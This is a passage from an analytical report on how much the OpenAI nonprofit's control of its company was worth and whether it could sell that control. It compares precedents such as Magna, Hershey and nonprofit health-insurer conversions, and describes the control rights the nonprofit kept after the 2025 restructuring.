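A table in McGraw Hill's *Voting Rights*, a textbook supplement, attributes to Nenova's paper figures of 2.0 percent for the United States and 2.8 percent for Canada. The table calls for some caution because it lists South Korea at 28.9 percent, well short of half. However, its 23.2 percent for both Brazil and Australia matches the figures Dyck and Zingales quote from an earlier version of her work.

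This method relies on small trades between people who will never run the company. They pay extra for a vote only because a rival bidder might one day want to buy it. If a founder already has 60 percent of the votes, nobody can win control by buying the rest, so those votes may trade for almost no premium even when control is very valuable. Nenova partly corrects for this by adjusting for the chance of a takeover, but she still treats her results as a lower bound on private benefits. The problem would have been worse at OpenAI, where investors could not have outvoted the nonprofit no matter how many interests they held.

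### Payments for giving up votes

Companies with two classes of shares sometimes merge them into one, a step known as unification. The holder of the high-vote shares loses control and often receives extra shares in return. The other shareholders pay to end that control rather than to acquire it, which is close to what OpenAI proposed.

The cost to them is dilution, because the extra shares reduce everyone else's percentage of the company:

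dilution = extra shares issued ÷ shares outstanding before the deal

If a company with 100 million shares gives its founder 5 million new shares for giving up the high-vote shares, the dilution is 5 percent. Any cash in the payment can be counted as shares at the market price.

In *The Value of Voting Rights to Majority Shareholders*, Hauser and Lauterbach studied 84 unifications. The controller received compensation in most of them. The price of a vote was higher when the majority holder lost a larger percentage of the votes and when a family controlled the company. It was lower when institutions such as pension funds owned more of the stock. In an earlier version of the paper, which covered 67 unifications, the median price of 1 percent of the votes was about 0.1 percent of the company's equity.

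These payments depend heavily on bargaining. A controller can demand more if other shareholders are desperate for change, and may give up control for no payment if the company needs new investors who insist on equal votes. The data cover only deals that went through, so they leave out controllers who wanted more than anyone would pay.

### Magna International

The largest of these payments in the Canadian record went to the family trust of Frank Stronach, who founded the car-parts maker Magna International. In 2010 the trust owned 726,829 Class B shares with 300 votes each, which gave it about 66 percent of the votes but less than 1 percent of the equity. This case most closely matches the nonprofit's position because the seller had full control and almost no equity, and control would pass to the shareholders generally instead of to one buyer.

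In May 2010 Magna proposed to buy and cancel the Class B shares for $300 million in cash and 9 million ordinary shares. The package was worth about $863 million, or $1,187 for each Class B share, according to Magna International's *Supplement to Management Information Circular/Proxy Statement* (2010). That was a premium of 1,799 percent over the ordinary shares' closing price of $62.53 the day before the announcement, and the dilution was 11.4 percent.

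The price was based on an estimate of what the other shareholders would gain. Investors valued Magna at a lower multiple of yearly earnings than similar companies, and analysts blamed this partly on Stronach's control. Magna's finance chief, Vincent Galifi, expected unification to close half the gap and add about $1.5 billion to the company's value. The Ontario Securities Commission's *Reasons for Decision* (2011) records his testimony that the trust and the other shareholders would split this gain about equally.

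Stronach might have accepted much less. Veritas, a research firm, estimated that on purely economic grounds he should have been willing to give up his votes and consulting contracts for about $270 million. If the estimates were right, any price between that and $1.5 billion could have left both sides better off. The trust refused to negotiate the price and received well over its estimated minimum. It also gained control of an electric-car joint venture, and Stronach's consulting contracts ran for another four years, with expected fees of about $120 million.

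CIBC, the investment bank that advised Magna's independent directors, compared the deal with 15 earlier Canadian unifications. Dilution in those cases ranged from zero to 3.04 percent and averaged 0.89 percent. Eight of the last ten controllers had received no premium. A group of large investors, including several public pension funds, called the payment to Stronach unprecedented and tried to stop the deal.

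CIBC declined to give an opinion on whether the price was fair, reasoning that the benefit to shareholders depended on future share prices, which it could not predict. The Lipton Archive's *Landmark Case Provides a Road Map for a Dual-Class Collapse* (2010), a law firm's memo on the case, adds that major investment banks generally do not give opinions on fairness between two classes of shareholders. This complicates OpenAI's promise of a fair valuation by independent advisers, because a bank can estimate what a company is worth without being willing to certify how much of it one owner should receive for giving up control.

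The Ontario Securities Commission ordered Magna to disclose more about how it arrived at the price, but did not find the deal abusive. Shareholders other than Stronach then approved the deal by three to one, and the courts upheld it that August, according to Fasken's *Magna completes $1.1 billion plan of arrangement to eliminate dual class share* (2010).

The market's response suggests that those shareholders made a reasonable choice. CIBC had calculated that they would break even if the ratio of Magna's value to its yearly earnings rose by 0.5, and the ratio rose by 0.9 within about two weeks of the announcement. The deal may not explain the whole rise, because Magna also reported strong earnings on the day of the announcement. But the shares of rivals that beat forecasts that season had fallen slightly on average.

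Stronach's bargaining position was stronger than the nonprofit's. He was content to keep control and could refuse any offer, whereas OpenAI's investors could demand their money back if the nonprofit kept control. Stronach also bargained with Magna's independent directors, while Altman was both OpenAI's chief executive and a director of the nonprofit that was supposed to bargain with the company.

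### Why a premium per share breaks down

The Magna payment looks absurd as a premium of 1,799 percent and merely high as a dilution of 11.4 percent. Both figures describe the same deal. They differ because the first spreads the price of control over the controller's own shares, and the second spreads it over the whole company:

dilution = controller's share of equity × premium per share

Goldcorp, a mining company in CIBC's sample, paid a premium of 42 percent to holders with 6.9 percent of its equity, so the dilution was 2.9 percent. Stronach's premium per share was more than 40 times Goldcorp's, but the cost to Magna's other shareholders was only about four times as large. CIBC therefore preferred dilution as the measure. It also noted that ordinary valuation methods estimate the price of acquiring control, whereas Magna was distributing control among its shareholders.

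Suppose control of OpenAI was worth 10 percent of the company, or $15.7 billion. If the nonprofit also owned 25 percent of the equity, the premium per share would be 40 percent. If it owned 1 percent, the premium would be 1,000 percent. If it owned no shares, the premium would be undefined because there would be no shares to divide by, even though the nonprofit's powers over the company would be the same in each case.

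The opposite calculation, which applies an ordinary 30 percent premium to whatever equity the nonprofit owned, is more dangerous because its results look sensible. It would value control at $11.8 billion if the nonprofit had a 25 percent stake, but the same control at $471 million if it had a 1 percent stake. The result depends on how much equity the nonprofit owns rather than on what it can do with its legal powers. Anyone pricing the nonprofit's control should therefore start from the value of the whole company.

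### The four methods applied to OpenAI

The table applies each method to the October 2024 valuation of $157 billion.

| Method | Control as a share of the company | Value at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover premium, common range | 20% to 40% | $31.4 billion to $62.8 billion |
| Block premium, US average (Dyck and Zingales) | 2%, or 3.5% adjusted | $3.1 billion to $5.5 billion |
| Block premium, 39-country average (Dyck and Zingales) | 14% | $22.0 billion |
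| Block premium, highest country average (Brazil) | 65% | $102.1 billion |
| Gap between share classes, US (McGraw Hill, from Nenova) | 2.0% | $3.1 billion |
| Unification, 15 Canadian cases (Magna International) | 0% to 3.04% | $0 to $4.8 billion |
| Unification, 0.1% of equity for each 1% of votes | 10% for all votes | $15.7 billion |
| Unification, Magna | 11.4% | $17.9 billion |

Even excluding Brazil, the estimates range from zero to more than $60 billion. Much of the spread arises because the methods measure different things. The two American averages, for listed companies whose controllers face strict laws, are both about $3 billion. The takeover range is far higher, partly because it includes expected savings.

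The $15.7 billion figure is based on the same price for each 1 percent of the votes. If the nonprofit had kept a quarter of the votes through its stock, the same rate would give $11.8 billion. But Hauser and Lauterbach found that controllers who lost more votes received more for each one, so a fixed rate may give too low a figure for a holder giving up complete control.

The $157 billion valuation is an unreliable base for these calculations because it may already include some of the benefit of removing the nonprofit's control. The October investors knew that OpenAI might soon remove that control and would owe them a refund if it did not restructure. In the Magna case, CIBC could use a share price from before the announcement, but OpenAI had no equivalent price.

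Investors' total gain provides another check. Howell (2010), in *The Dual Class Stock Structure in the United States*, found that the combined market value of 95 American companies rose by 3.55 percent when they announced unifications. A gain of that size would have been worth $5.6 billion to OpenAI's owners, who would not willingly have paid $17.9 billion for it. Galifi expected a much larger gain at Magna, about a fifth of the value of its shares. A corporate lawyer told Transformer that ending the charity's control would significantly raise OpenAI's value to investors, but gave no figure.

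In early 2025 a group led by Musk bid $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets, and Zingales argued in the podcast episode *Profit or Purpose?* (Capitalisn't, 2025) that this set a minimum price. The bid covered both the nonprofit's control and its claim on profits, so it doesn't show what either was worth alone.

### Mowshowitz's estimate

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz made a much higher estimate in 2024, before OpenAI published its plan. He took a figure of 20 to 40 percent for control premiums from Wikipedia, and noted that premiums tend to be higher where minority shareholders have less protection. Since OpenAI's investors had very little protection, he thought the nonprofit should receive at least 40 percent of the company's value for control, plus payment for its claim on future profits. On this view, a stake of about a quarter would have been low even as payment for control alone.

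He was right to apply the 40 percent to the whole company, because a bidder in an ordinary takeover pays the premium on every share, and the nonprofit controlled all of OpenAI. Applying it only to the nonprofit's own stake would have repeated the per-share mistake.

The range itself is harder to defend because it describes takeovers, in which part of the premium pays for savings that OpenAI's plan would not have produced. Studies that isolate the value of control in American companies find 2 to 3.5 percent. Even Magna's unification, an extreme case, reached only 11.4 percent.

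The international evidence partly supports Mowshowitz's point about investor protection. In ten of the 39 countries that Dyck and Zingales studied, control was worth more than 25 percent of a company's equity, and these were generally countries where small shareholders were easier to exploit. If OpenAI resembled a company in Italy or Mexico more than a listed American one, a figure of 30 or 40 percent would be plausible. But controllers in those countries could enrich themselves. OpenAI's investors had agreed to let the nonprofit sacrifice their profits for its mission, which gave its directors no right to take those profits for themselves.

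At 40 percent of OpenAI's valuation, control would also have cost far more than moving the company's staff to Microsoft, which was estimated in 2023 to cost about $25 billion. OpenAI had grown a lot since then, though.

On the market evidence alone, a range of about $3 billion to $22 billion is easier to justify than Mowshowitz's minimum of $62.8 billion. The low end assumes OpenAI is like a listed American company, and the high end uses the average across all 39 countries. Mowshowitz also argued that control was especially valuable for the nonprofit's charitable purpose, and that one could even call it priceless. We can't test this argument with share prices, because they measure what control is worth to people who want to make money from it.

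### Benefits that a charity may not take

Dyck and Zingales describe several ways a controller can profit at other shareholders' expense. A controller can enjoy perks that the company pays for. A controller can also have the company buy supplies from the controller's own business at slightly inflated prices, which is hard to prove in court, or learn of a promising investment through the company and pursue it privately. A buyer who expects to gain $1 billion in these ways will pay up to $1 billion more for control.

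A charity's directors may not run it to enrich themselves, so the people who controlled OpenAI could not legally take most of these benefits. If such private benefits were the only source of value, control would have been worth almost nothing to the nonprofit, and a rational seller in its position would have accepted any positive price.

But control also gave the nonprofit a way to protect its mission. If the company had a model ready that would earn $10 billion, and the nonprofit's board blocked its release because it thought the model was dangerous, an investor would record a $10 billion loss. The board would regard preventing harm as the reason for having control. The more often the board expected to make such decisions, the more its control would be worth to the mission and the more investors would pay to remove it.

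Zingales made a similar argument on Capitalisn't. OpenAI's early investors could already earn up to 100 times their money, and he could see the nonprofit's control getting in their way only when the most profitable course was bad for humanity. In his view, those were exactly the cases in which the nonprofit should not let investors take over.

This goes too far, because investors had other reasons to dislike the arrangement. Later investors had lower caps, and when the board dismissed Altman in 2023, it showed that it could put investors' money at risk with little explanation. Some would have paid for a more predictable company even if they expected never to disagree with the nonprofit about safety. A price based on investors' gain would therefore cover both the removal of ordinary business risk, which the nonprofit could accept without harming its mission, and the removal of its power to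 stop the company from doing something dangerous.

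## The first half of 2025: whether a charity may sell control, and on what terms

The price of control matters only if the nonprofit was free to sell it. Not for Private Gain, an April 2025 letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, argued that the nonprofit could not sell control at any price. The signatories included the economists Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz and the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, all Nobel laureates. Zingales, who with Dyck estimated what control is worth to a buyer, also signed.

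### Control as part of the charitable purpose

The signatories started from the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, the document that creates a Delaware corporation and sets out its purpose. The version filed in April 2020 gives the purpose as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", and rules out "the private gain of any person". That wording does not require OpenAI to build AGI itself. Brockman likewise said in 2019 that "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it". To justify selling control, the directors would therefore have had to show that the sale made AGI more likely to benefit everyone, not just that it would help the company build AGI sooner.

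The signatories regarded control as the nonprofit's main way of doing this. A board that runs an AI company can delay a model, share the technology, or stop competing and help a safer rival, which OpenAI's Charter commits the company to do in some circumstances. The signatories accepted that a rich foundation could in principle buy some influence over AGI, but thought it could no longer buy as much as the nonprofit already had. They compared the plan to a charity for safe nuclear technology selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other good works.

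The signatories also objected to OpenAI's plan for how the nonprofit would spend its money. Not for Private Gain cited California cases holding that a charity must use its assets for the purposes for which it received them, even if another use would also do good. By that standard, a foundation that used the proceeds to cure a disease would still have failed to serve its own purpose.

The nonprofit's original purpose was mainly to fund AI research, Rose Chan Loui said on Capitalisn't. Chan Loui directs UCLA's centre on philanthropy and nonprofits and wrote *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries* with Aprill and Horwitz. She said OpenAI narrowed the purpose after creating the company, and that someone had told her this was deliberate, because there had been incidents in which people took risks. Under the older wording, the nonprofit could more easily have sold control and spent the money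 on research grants.

### What Oberly v. Kirby supports

The letter's signatories relied on *Oberly v. Kirby*, the 1991 case about the Kirby foundation's share swap. The Supreme Court of Delaware wrote that any action posing a "palpable and identifiable threat" to a charity's goals would be contrary to its certificate and therefore ultra vires, meaning beyond the corporation's legal powers. The signatories argued that giving up control of OpenAI was such an action. If they were right, neither a fair price nor approval by directors with no personal stake in the deal would have made it lawful.

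The court wrote those words while deciding whether Fred Kirby had wronged the foundation by secretly making his wife and children members of it and then removing his siblings from the board, not while discussing a sale. It found that he had treated his siblings badly but had not harmed the foundation. In the same passage, it said that courts cannot second-guess the wisdom of a charity's decisions if they are valid on their face. It then also upheld the share swap, so the letter's rule comes from a case that the challengers lost.

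The facts of the case support the letter's argument more than the outcome does. The Kirby foundation's certificate allowed it to support almost any religious, charitable, scientific, literary or educational cause, and one block of shares could fund those as well as another. The challengers also argued that the foundation's members should have approved the swap, since Alleghany stock made up 80 percent of its assets. The court looked at the effect of the deal instead of its size, reasoning that the foundation was in the "business" of holding investments and giving away the profits, and remained so after the swap.

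OpenAI's nonprofit would have changed its business from directing the development of AI to holding stock and making grants. The Delaware court's reasoning concerned members' approval and does not settle whether a charity may make such a change, but it suggests that the change deserves more scrutiny than an exchange of investments.

Under *Oberly*, a charity's right to sell control depends on whether the sale threatens its purpose, which is partly a question of fact. If directors with no conflict of interest had found good evidence that OpenAI would fall far behind its rivals with the nonprofit in charge, they could have argued that control of a failing company would do little for humanity, and a court might have deferred to them. The letter's signatories thought OpenAI had published no such evidence, and their first request was that the attorneys general demand it.

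### Chan Loui's case for selling at the right price

Chan Loui thought the nonprofit could in principle sell control, but that compensating it for that control would be very hard. Of the lawyers who spoke to Transformer, she and Horwitz thought a buyer had to pay for control as well as for the nonprofit's financial stake. Karen Blackistone, general counsel at the investment firm Hangar Management, disagreed.

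This disagreement could change the fair price by billions of dollars. Press reports in late 2024 said that the nonprofit would receive stock worth about $37.5 billion. If its claim on future profits was worth $30 billion, the nonprofit would have been overpaid by $7.5 billion on Blackistone's view, while on Chan Loui's the deal would have been fair only if control was worth no more than $7.5 billion.

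Chan Loui was also unsure which assets the nonprofit should be paid for. On Capitalisn't, she said the most aggressive case for the nonprofit was that it had supplied about $140 million, the first employees and the original intellectual property, so everything the company had since produced came from it. But investors had put in far more money, and their rights to profits came ahead of the nonprofit's. Even with a list of assets, she did not know how to value them.

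She doubted that the nonprofit could use its control anyway. In late 2024 she told Transformer that the proposal suggested the nonprofit might already have lost control, and that perhaps the best it could hope for was to "take the money and run". Control is worth less to the mission if the nonprofit can't use it. If the directors believed they could stop a dangerous release only one time in ten, because staff and investors would defeat them the other nine, they might reasonably sell for a tenth of what they would otherwise demand.

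By that reasoning, directors who neglected their job by never using their power could cite its weakness as a reason to sell it cheaply. Not for Private Gain argued instead that if the structure was not working, the attorneys general should enforce it. It asked them to ensure that the board had independent directors, its own staff and budget, and prompt answers from management.

By April 2025 Chan Loui preferred a compromise over a complete sale, in which the nonprofit could accept a minority stake but have extra votes on safety, so that it could still stop the company in an emergency. She thought it could take less money in exchange for those votes, because money was not its goal. Alternatively, she suggested making the nonprofit fully independent, paying it fair market value and letting it support whichever developer it trusted most, possibly Anthropic, a rival AI company. This follows a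 principle of charity law that when a charity can't carry on as before, its assets should go to something as close as possible to its original purpose.

Giving the nonprofit extra votes on safety would also have let investors buy its say over ordinary commercial decisions while leaving it a veto over dangerous ones. Investors who only wanted a more predictable business could have accepted this offer. Those who refused it would have shown that they objected to the veto.

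### Whether investors needed control at all

Zingales doubted that investors needed control, except to overrule the nonprofit when profit and the public interest conflicted. On Capitalisn't he added that a slower or poorer OpenAI was not in itself a reason to sell, because a nonprofit is not supposed to pursue profit. OpenAI had already committed in its Charter to stop competing with, and start assisting, any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI before it did.

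His co-host, the journalist Bethany McLean, thought this argument was out of date, because many other companies were now building similar systems and OpenAI shutting down would be "a blip" in AI development. If she was right, control of OpenAI was worth much less to the mission in 2025 than when its founders thought they might get to AGI first. The nonprofit could still prevent harm from OpenAI's systems, but not from those of other companies.

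Zingales also suggested how to divide the money if there was a deal. Leaving aside investors' earlier claims, he thought the charity should receive all of OpenAI's value before any new investment, plus at least a fraction of the value that new investment added. If the company was worth $150 billion beforehand and new investment created $50 billion of value beyond its own cost, the charity would get $150 billion and at least part of the $50 billion. In practice, investors and employees already had rights to much of the $150 billion, so their claims could not be left aside.

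He also worried that if OpenAI could drop its purpose once enough money was at stake, donors and employees would have little reason to trust any organization's statement of purpose. McLean replied that charities rarely have hundreds of billions of dollars at stake, so the case might not set a precedent.

### OpenAI's reply

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. Ten days later OpenAI's lawyers wrote to Bonta to answer the petition from the San Francisco Foundation and other groups. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action to Protect the Charitable Nature* (2025) explained why the company wanted to change its structure, but because of the announcement it did not have to defend a sale of control.

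The lawyers wrote that many potential investors had declined to join recent funding rounds because OpenAI did not offer "traditional and easy-to-understand equity interests". Meanwhile, Google planned to spend $75 billion on AI that year, and Meta as much as $65 billion. The lawyers argued that if OpenAI could not keep up, companies with no charitable mission might end up with AGI.

This complaint concerns the form of the investment, not the nonprofit's control. An investor might dislike capped profit shares but be happy to own ordinary stock in a company whose directors a charity appoints. Not for Private Gain had pointed out in April that OpenAI had never explained why simplifying its capital structure required removing the nonprofit. OpenAI's decision in May suggests that removing it was unnecessary. The evidence that investors objected to nonprofit control itself is weaker. It includes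 OpenAI's complaint in December 2024 about whose interests the board could consider, and the corporate lawyer's opinion in Transformer that OpenAI would be worth more to investors without the charity's control.

The argument about competition also assumes that OpenAI would use the technology better than the runner-up, because otherwise humanity would not benefit from OpenAI winning the race. Not for Private Gain argued that the main reason to expect this was the nonprofit's duty to the public, which the original plan would have removed from the organization building AGI. OpenAI could reply that a weaker safeguard at a leading company does more good than a strong one at a company nobody uses. Whether that is true depends on how much weaker the safeguard becomes and how far the company would otherwise fall behind, and OpenAI's letter estimates neither.

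OpenAI also took a narrow view of what the nonprofit owned, saying that its charitable assets were "principally" its financial stakes in the company. An independent valuation had set the terms on which the nonprofit received one of these stakes in 2019. The lawyers said that nobody had diverted the stakes and that the nonprofit would now swap them for stock. They also said that control would not change, so no valuation based on a change of control was required and Musk's bid was irrelevant.

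If a charity owns almost nothing but financial stakes, it can give up control without its accounts showing much of a loss. The claim that no valuation was needed is true only if the nonprofit's control was as strong after the change as before it.

### When control lowers a company's value

If investors did avoid OpenAI because of the nonprofit's control, that control would reduce the price of every stake in the company, including the nonprofit's own.

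Suppose OpenAI would be worth $300 billion without nonprofit control and $240 billion with it, and the nonprofit owns 25 percent. Its stake would be worth $60 billion if it kept control and $75 billion if it gave control up. If we count only the stake, control is worth minus $15 billion to the nonprofit, which would be better off giving it away.

But the other owners would gain $45 billion if control disappeared, so they should be willing to pay the nonprofit up to that amount. Control can therefore look like a financial burden to the nonprofit and still sell for a very high price. If the nonprofit gave up control for nothing, it would gain $15 billion but miss the chance to bargain for up to $45 billion more.

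Neither figure includes the mission. To add it, let G be the rise in the company's total value when control ends, s the nonprofit's share of the equity, and M the amount of money that would make up for the mission's loss:

investors' highest price = (1 − s) × G

nonprofit's lowest price = M − s × G

With the figures above, if M is $40 billion, the nonprofit should accept anything over $25 billion and investors would pay up to $45 billion, so a deal is possible. If M is $70 billion, the nonprofit needs at least $55 billion, which is more than investors would pay. In general, a price that suits both sides exists only if M is no greater than G. The nonprofit's share of the equity affects the price but not whether a deal is possible.

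In these terms, the letter's signatories thought no amount of money would be enough, so M had no upper limit. Chan Loui thought M was very hard to measure and might be shrinking as the board lost its practical power. McLean's argument implies that M had already shrunk because OpenAI had so many rivals.

The value of G is uncertain too, because the nonprofit may have made the company more valuable in some ways. Chan Loui recounted on Capitalisn't that in OpenAI's early days Brockman offered jobs to ten AI researchers at salaries well below what Google or Microsoft would pay, and nine accepted. They liked working for an organization that put the public good above profit. By 2025 OpenAI was arguing in court that its structure made it harder to recruit and keep skilled people, who wanted ordinary equity. The nonprofit may have stopped helping OpenAI recruit, and begun to hinder it, once the company's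 shares could make employees rich.

### The attempt to sell Hershey

One charity's attempt to sell control of a listed company gives an unusually direct measurement of G. The Milton Hershey School Trust, a Pennsylvania charity, funds a boarding school for children from poor families. It owned roughly 30 percent of the shares in the Hershey Company, the chocolate maker, but held more than 75 percent of the votes through a special class of stock.

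In 2002 the trustees decided to sell because more than half of the trust's money was in Hershey, which exposed the school to any fall in the company's shares. The office of Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, had urged them to diversify. When the Wall Street Journal reported the plan on 25 July, Hershey's share price rose from $62.50 to $78.30 in a day.

Residents of Hershey feared for their jobs and organized a campaign to "Derail the Sale". Fisher, who was running for governor, went to court to stop the sale. His main witness, a former Hershey chief executive, predicted that a buyer would cut jobs and close the oldest factory. The court issued a preliminary injunction in early September, the trustees abandoned the plan two weeks later, and the share price fell to $65.

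Klick and Sitkoff (2008), in *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control*, estimated how much of these movements came from news about the sale. They predicted each day's change in Hershey's share price from its past relationship with the wider stock market, then subtracted that prediction from the actual change. News of the sale raised the share price by 25.5 percent, and the cancellation lowered it by nearly 12 percent. When they also allowed for movements in the share prices of three other food and confectionery companies, the estimated rise fell to 22.6 percent.

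They calculated from the 25.5 percent that blocking the sale cost Hershey's shareholders about $2.7 billion (range $2.4 billion to $3 billion). The trust's share of that loss was about $850 million, or about 15 percent of its assets.

These dollar figures look too high because Klick and Sitkoff multiplied 25.5 percent by Hershey's market value after the jump, $10.7 billion. The percentage measures the rise from the previous day's price, when the company was worth about $8.5 billion. From that starting value, the cost to shareholders was about $2.2 billion, which matches the rise of $15.80 a share, and the trust's part was just under $700 million. The correction doesn't change their conclusion that the trust's control made the company much less valuable.

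Not all of the $2.2 billion was the price of control. Klick and Sitkoff list several possible reasons for the jump, including better management under a new owner, savings from a merger, and the chance that a buyer would overpay. They also suggest that Hershey's managers had avoided profitable risks because poor children depended on the dividends. This caution comes from having a charity in charge and is the closest to what investors feared at OpenAI.

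At Hershey, control had a negative financial value for the charity. The sale would have increased the value of the trust's shares by nearly $700 million and that of the other shareholders' shares by about $1.5 billion. It would have done very little harm to the mission, because the school needs money but does not need to control a chocolate company. With M close to zero and G at around $2 billion, the trustees had a strong case for selling.

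The courts still stopped them, and Not for Private Gain cited the decision in its favour. A Pennsylvania appeals court described a "symbiotic relationship" between the trust and the company and, according to the letter, found that even a control premium would be inadequate. The decision is a useful precedent for the idea that money can't always replace control, but its reasoning is much weaker than the argument about OpenAI. The main harm Fisher described was to local workers and residents, who were not the trust's main beneficiaries. Klick and Sitkoff concluded that his intervention had hurt the children it was supposed to protect, and put the cost to the trust at about $67,000 per town resident.

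The Hershey trustees also wanted to sell so that they could exchange a risky holding in one company for a safer mix of investments. That reason did not apply to OpenAI's plan, under which the nonprofit would have given up control and received stock in the same company. It would have been just as exposed to OpenAI's failure and less able to prevent it.

The case also shows a risk of relying on elected officials. Zingales noticed that OpenAI heavily emphasized California in its promises of charitable work, and Bonta was due to face re-election there. Bonta might have found it easier to approve a deal that pleased Californians, whatever it did for people elsewhere.

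### Nonprofit health insurers

The petitioners who wrote to Bonta preferred the precedent of health-care conversions. California approved one of the largest in 1996, when Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit insurer, finished converting into the for-profit company WellPoint. Two new foundations received assets worth about $3 billion. One, the California HealthCare Foundation, took WellPoint stock but had to sell it gradually and give most of the proceeds to the other, the California Endowment. The foundations therefore received the insurer's financial value but no lasting power over how it was run.

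Maryland refused a similar deal in March 2003. CareFirst, a nonprofit insurer, wanted to become a for-profit company and sell itself to WellPoint for $1.37 billion. The state's insurance commissioner, Steven Larsen, found that CareFirst's directors had failed to obtain fair value and had paid too little attention to its nonprofit mission. WellPoint would have bought the whole company, so one price covered both the insurer's future profits and the right to run it. A regulator could judge whether $1.37 billion was enough without working out how much of that paid for control.

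That approach would not have worked for OpenAI's December 2024 plan. The nonprofit had only a partial claim on the company's profits but complete control, and no single buyer was taking over both. A regulator who checked only that the nonprofit's new stock was worth as much as its old profit claim would have valued control at zero.

OpenAI rejected the comparison for other reasons, saying that the nonprofit itself was not converting into a for-profit company and that California's rules on such deals applied specifically to health facilities. Both points are correct, but neither explains why a charity that gives up control of a valuable business should receive less outside health care.

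A more important difference is what a foundation can do with the money afterwards. A foundation with $3 billion can serve much the same purpose as a nonprofit insurer by paying for clinics and treatment, and the state still regulates the insurer it separated from. But although a foundation with $37.5 billion can pay for research on AI safety, it can't order OpenAI to delay a model.

### Why a buyer's price leaves out the mission

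A buyer has no reason to pay for harm that control would have prevented to other people. Suppose that OpenAI's board sees a 1 percent chance that the company will one day want to release a system that would do $10 trillion of damage around the world, and thinks that it would succeed in stopping the release one time in five. Its control then prevents an expected $20 billion of harm:

0.01 × 0.2 × $10 trillion = $20 billion

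If the board raises its estimate of the danger from 1 percent to 5 percent, the figure becomes $100 billion. The investors' highest price might hardly change, because most of the $10 trillion would fall on people who own no OpenAI stock. It could rise if investors also expected higher profits from a more powerful system and thought the nonprofit was more likely to interfere.

An auction would not solve this problem. Governments, rival companies and investment funds might all bid for control of OpenAI, but the highest bid would show only what control was worth to that bidder. The nonprofit would still have to decide how much humanity would lose by the sale, using probabilities that nobody knows well. Bankers can estimate G from market prices, but M depends on judgements about AI safety that OpenAI's certificate leaves to the nonprofit's directors, under the supervision of two attorneys general.

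The terms of a deal can reduce M as well as pay for it. Chan Loui's proposal for extra votes on safety, for example, would have reduced it. After OpenAI's announcement in May, an update from Not for Private Gain, by some of the people who wrote the letter, made a similar point. It asked for the new corporation's certificate to put the mission ahead of shareholders' interests, and for the nonprofit to have the power to dismiss the corporation's directors and executives. It warned that without terms like these, the nonprofit could keep nominal control but lose much of its ability to protect the mission.

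## May to October 2025: which control rights were kept, narrowed and lost

On 5 May 2025, OpenAI announced that it still planned to create a PBC with ordinary stock, but that the nonprofit would stay in control. OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, said the decision came after "hearing from civic leaders" and talking to the attorneys general of Delaware and California, according to Engadget's *OpenAI’s new for-profit plan leaves many unanswered questions*.

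OpenAI did not explain what it meant by control. Horwitz, one of Aprill's co-authors, wondered whether the nonprofit would always choose the company's directors and whether investors would have a say. Michael Dorff, who directs a business law institute at UCLA, told Engadget that the nonprofit could keep control in several ways. It could own most of the ordinary shares, which would put it in charge "at least for a while". But if it owned 51 of 100 shares and the company sold three new ones to investors, its stake would fall to 49.5 percent. Shares with extra votes would preserve its control for longer. Dorff thought a separate class of stock with the right to elect a majority of the board would be better still.

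OpenAI had already considered special voting rights for the nonprofit in February 2025, when Musk was trying to buy its assets. *OpenAI considers new powers for its nonprofit board* (Nolan, 2025) reported that the purpose was to fend off a hostile takeover. Voting rights that let a charity supervise a company's managers can also protect those managers from an outside buyer.

OpenAI's letter to Bonta ten days after the announcement made clear that the nonprofit would be able to dismiss the company's directors, according to Obsolete's *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*. Tyler Whitmer of Not for Private Gain welcomed this but called it "a far cry from the direct control" that the nonprofit still had. While in office, a PBC's directors have a legal duty to balance the mission against profit, even if the nonprofit can dismiss them.

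Investors seemed untroubled. SoftBank, a Japanese conglomerate, had agreed to invest $30 billion and could withdraw $10 billion of it if the restructuring failed. Its finance chief said that for SoftBank "nothing has really changed". He may have cared only about getting ordinary stock, or he may have thought the nonprofit's remaining control would be too weak to matter.

The final terms came in October. OpenAI signed the MOU with California on 27 October, and Delaware issued its Statement of No Objection on 28 October. The company's new certificate of incorporation took effect that morning, and OpenAI adopted new bylaws the same month. The attorneys general can enforce the promises OpenAI made to them, while the certificate and bylaws are the company's own rules.

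### Appointing and removing directors

Under the MOU, only the nonprofit's board can appoint the company's directors or decide to give up the Class N stock that carries this power. Aguilar and Bracy describe the stock as a single special share. According to Donovan's *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation*, the certificate authorizes 17,870,000,001 shares of common stock. A single Class N share would explain the extra one.

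This power is as complete as the one the nonprofit had before. Fortune (2026) reported that the nonprofit "ceded 74% control", a figure that reflects its 26 percent of the stock, not this power.

The nonprofit now shares the power to remove directors. The MOU grants it the "sole power and authority" to appoint directors but only the "power and authority" to remove them, and the Delaware Department of Justice made the same distinction in its announcement. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reported, contrary to these documents, that the nonprofit had the sole power to do both. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) cites Article V of the certificate, under which a two-thirds vote of stockholders can also remove a director. Stockholders other than the nonprofit cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

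In practice, the other stockholders would struggle to remove anyone the nonprofit wanted to keep. They own 74 percent of the shares, so if each share carries one vote and removal requires two-thirds of all shares, holders of about 90 percent of their shares would have to vote for it. Without Microsoft's 27 percent they would have only 47 percent, so they could not remove anyone unless Microsoft agreed.

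That protection depends on the nonprofit's ordinary stock. If it sold its whole stake, it could no longer vote against a removal. New share issues would dilute its vote more gradually. At 10 percent of the stock, for example, the nonprofit would be outvoted if holders of about 74 percent of the other shares opposed it.

Stockholders can remove directors but cannot choose their replacements. On a board of seven, they could remove two directors in a year, and the nonprofit would fill both seats. They therefore cannot take over the board, but they can punish directors they think care too much about the mission. Not For Private Gain argued that any such power weakens the nonprofit's control. Before the recapitalization, investors had no vote on removing directors.

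### Dismissing the chief executive

A simple majority of the nonprofit's board used to be enough to dismiss the chief executive. In November 2023, four of the six directors dismissed Altman, according to The Economist's *OpenAI's weird governance structure meant investors had no say*. Under bylaws the company adopted in October 2025, the decision belongs to the company's own non-employee directors, and two-thirds of them must agree.

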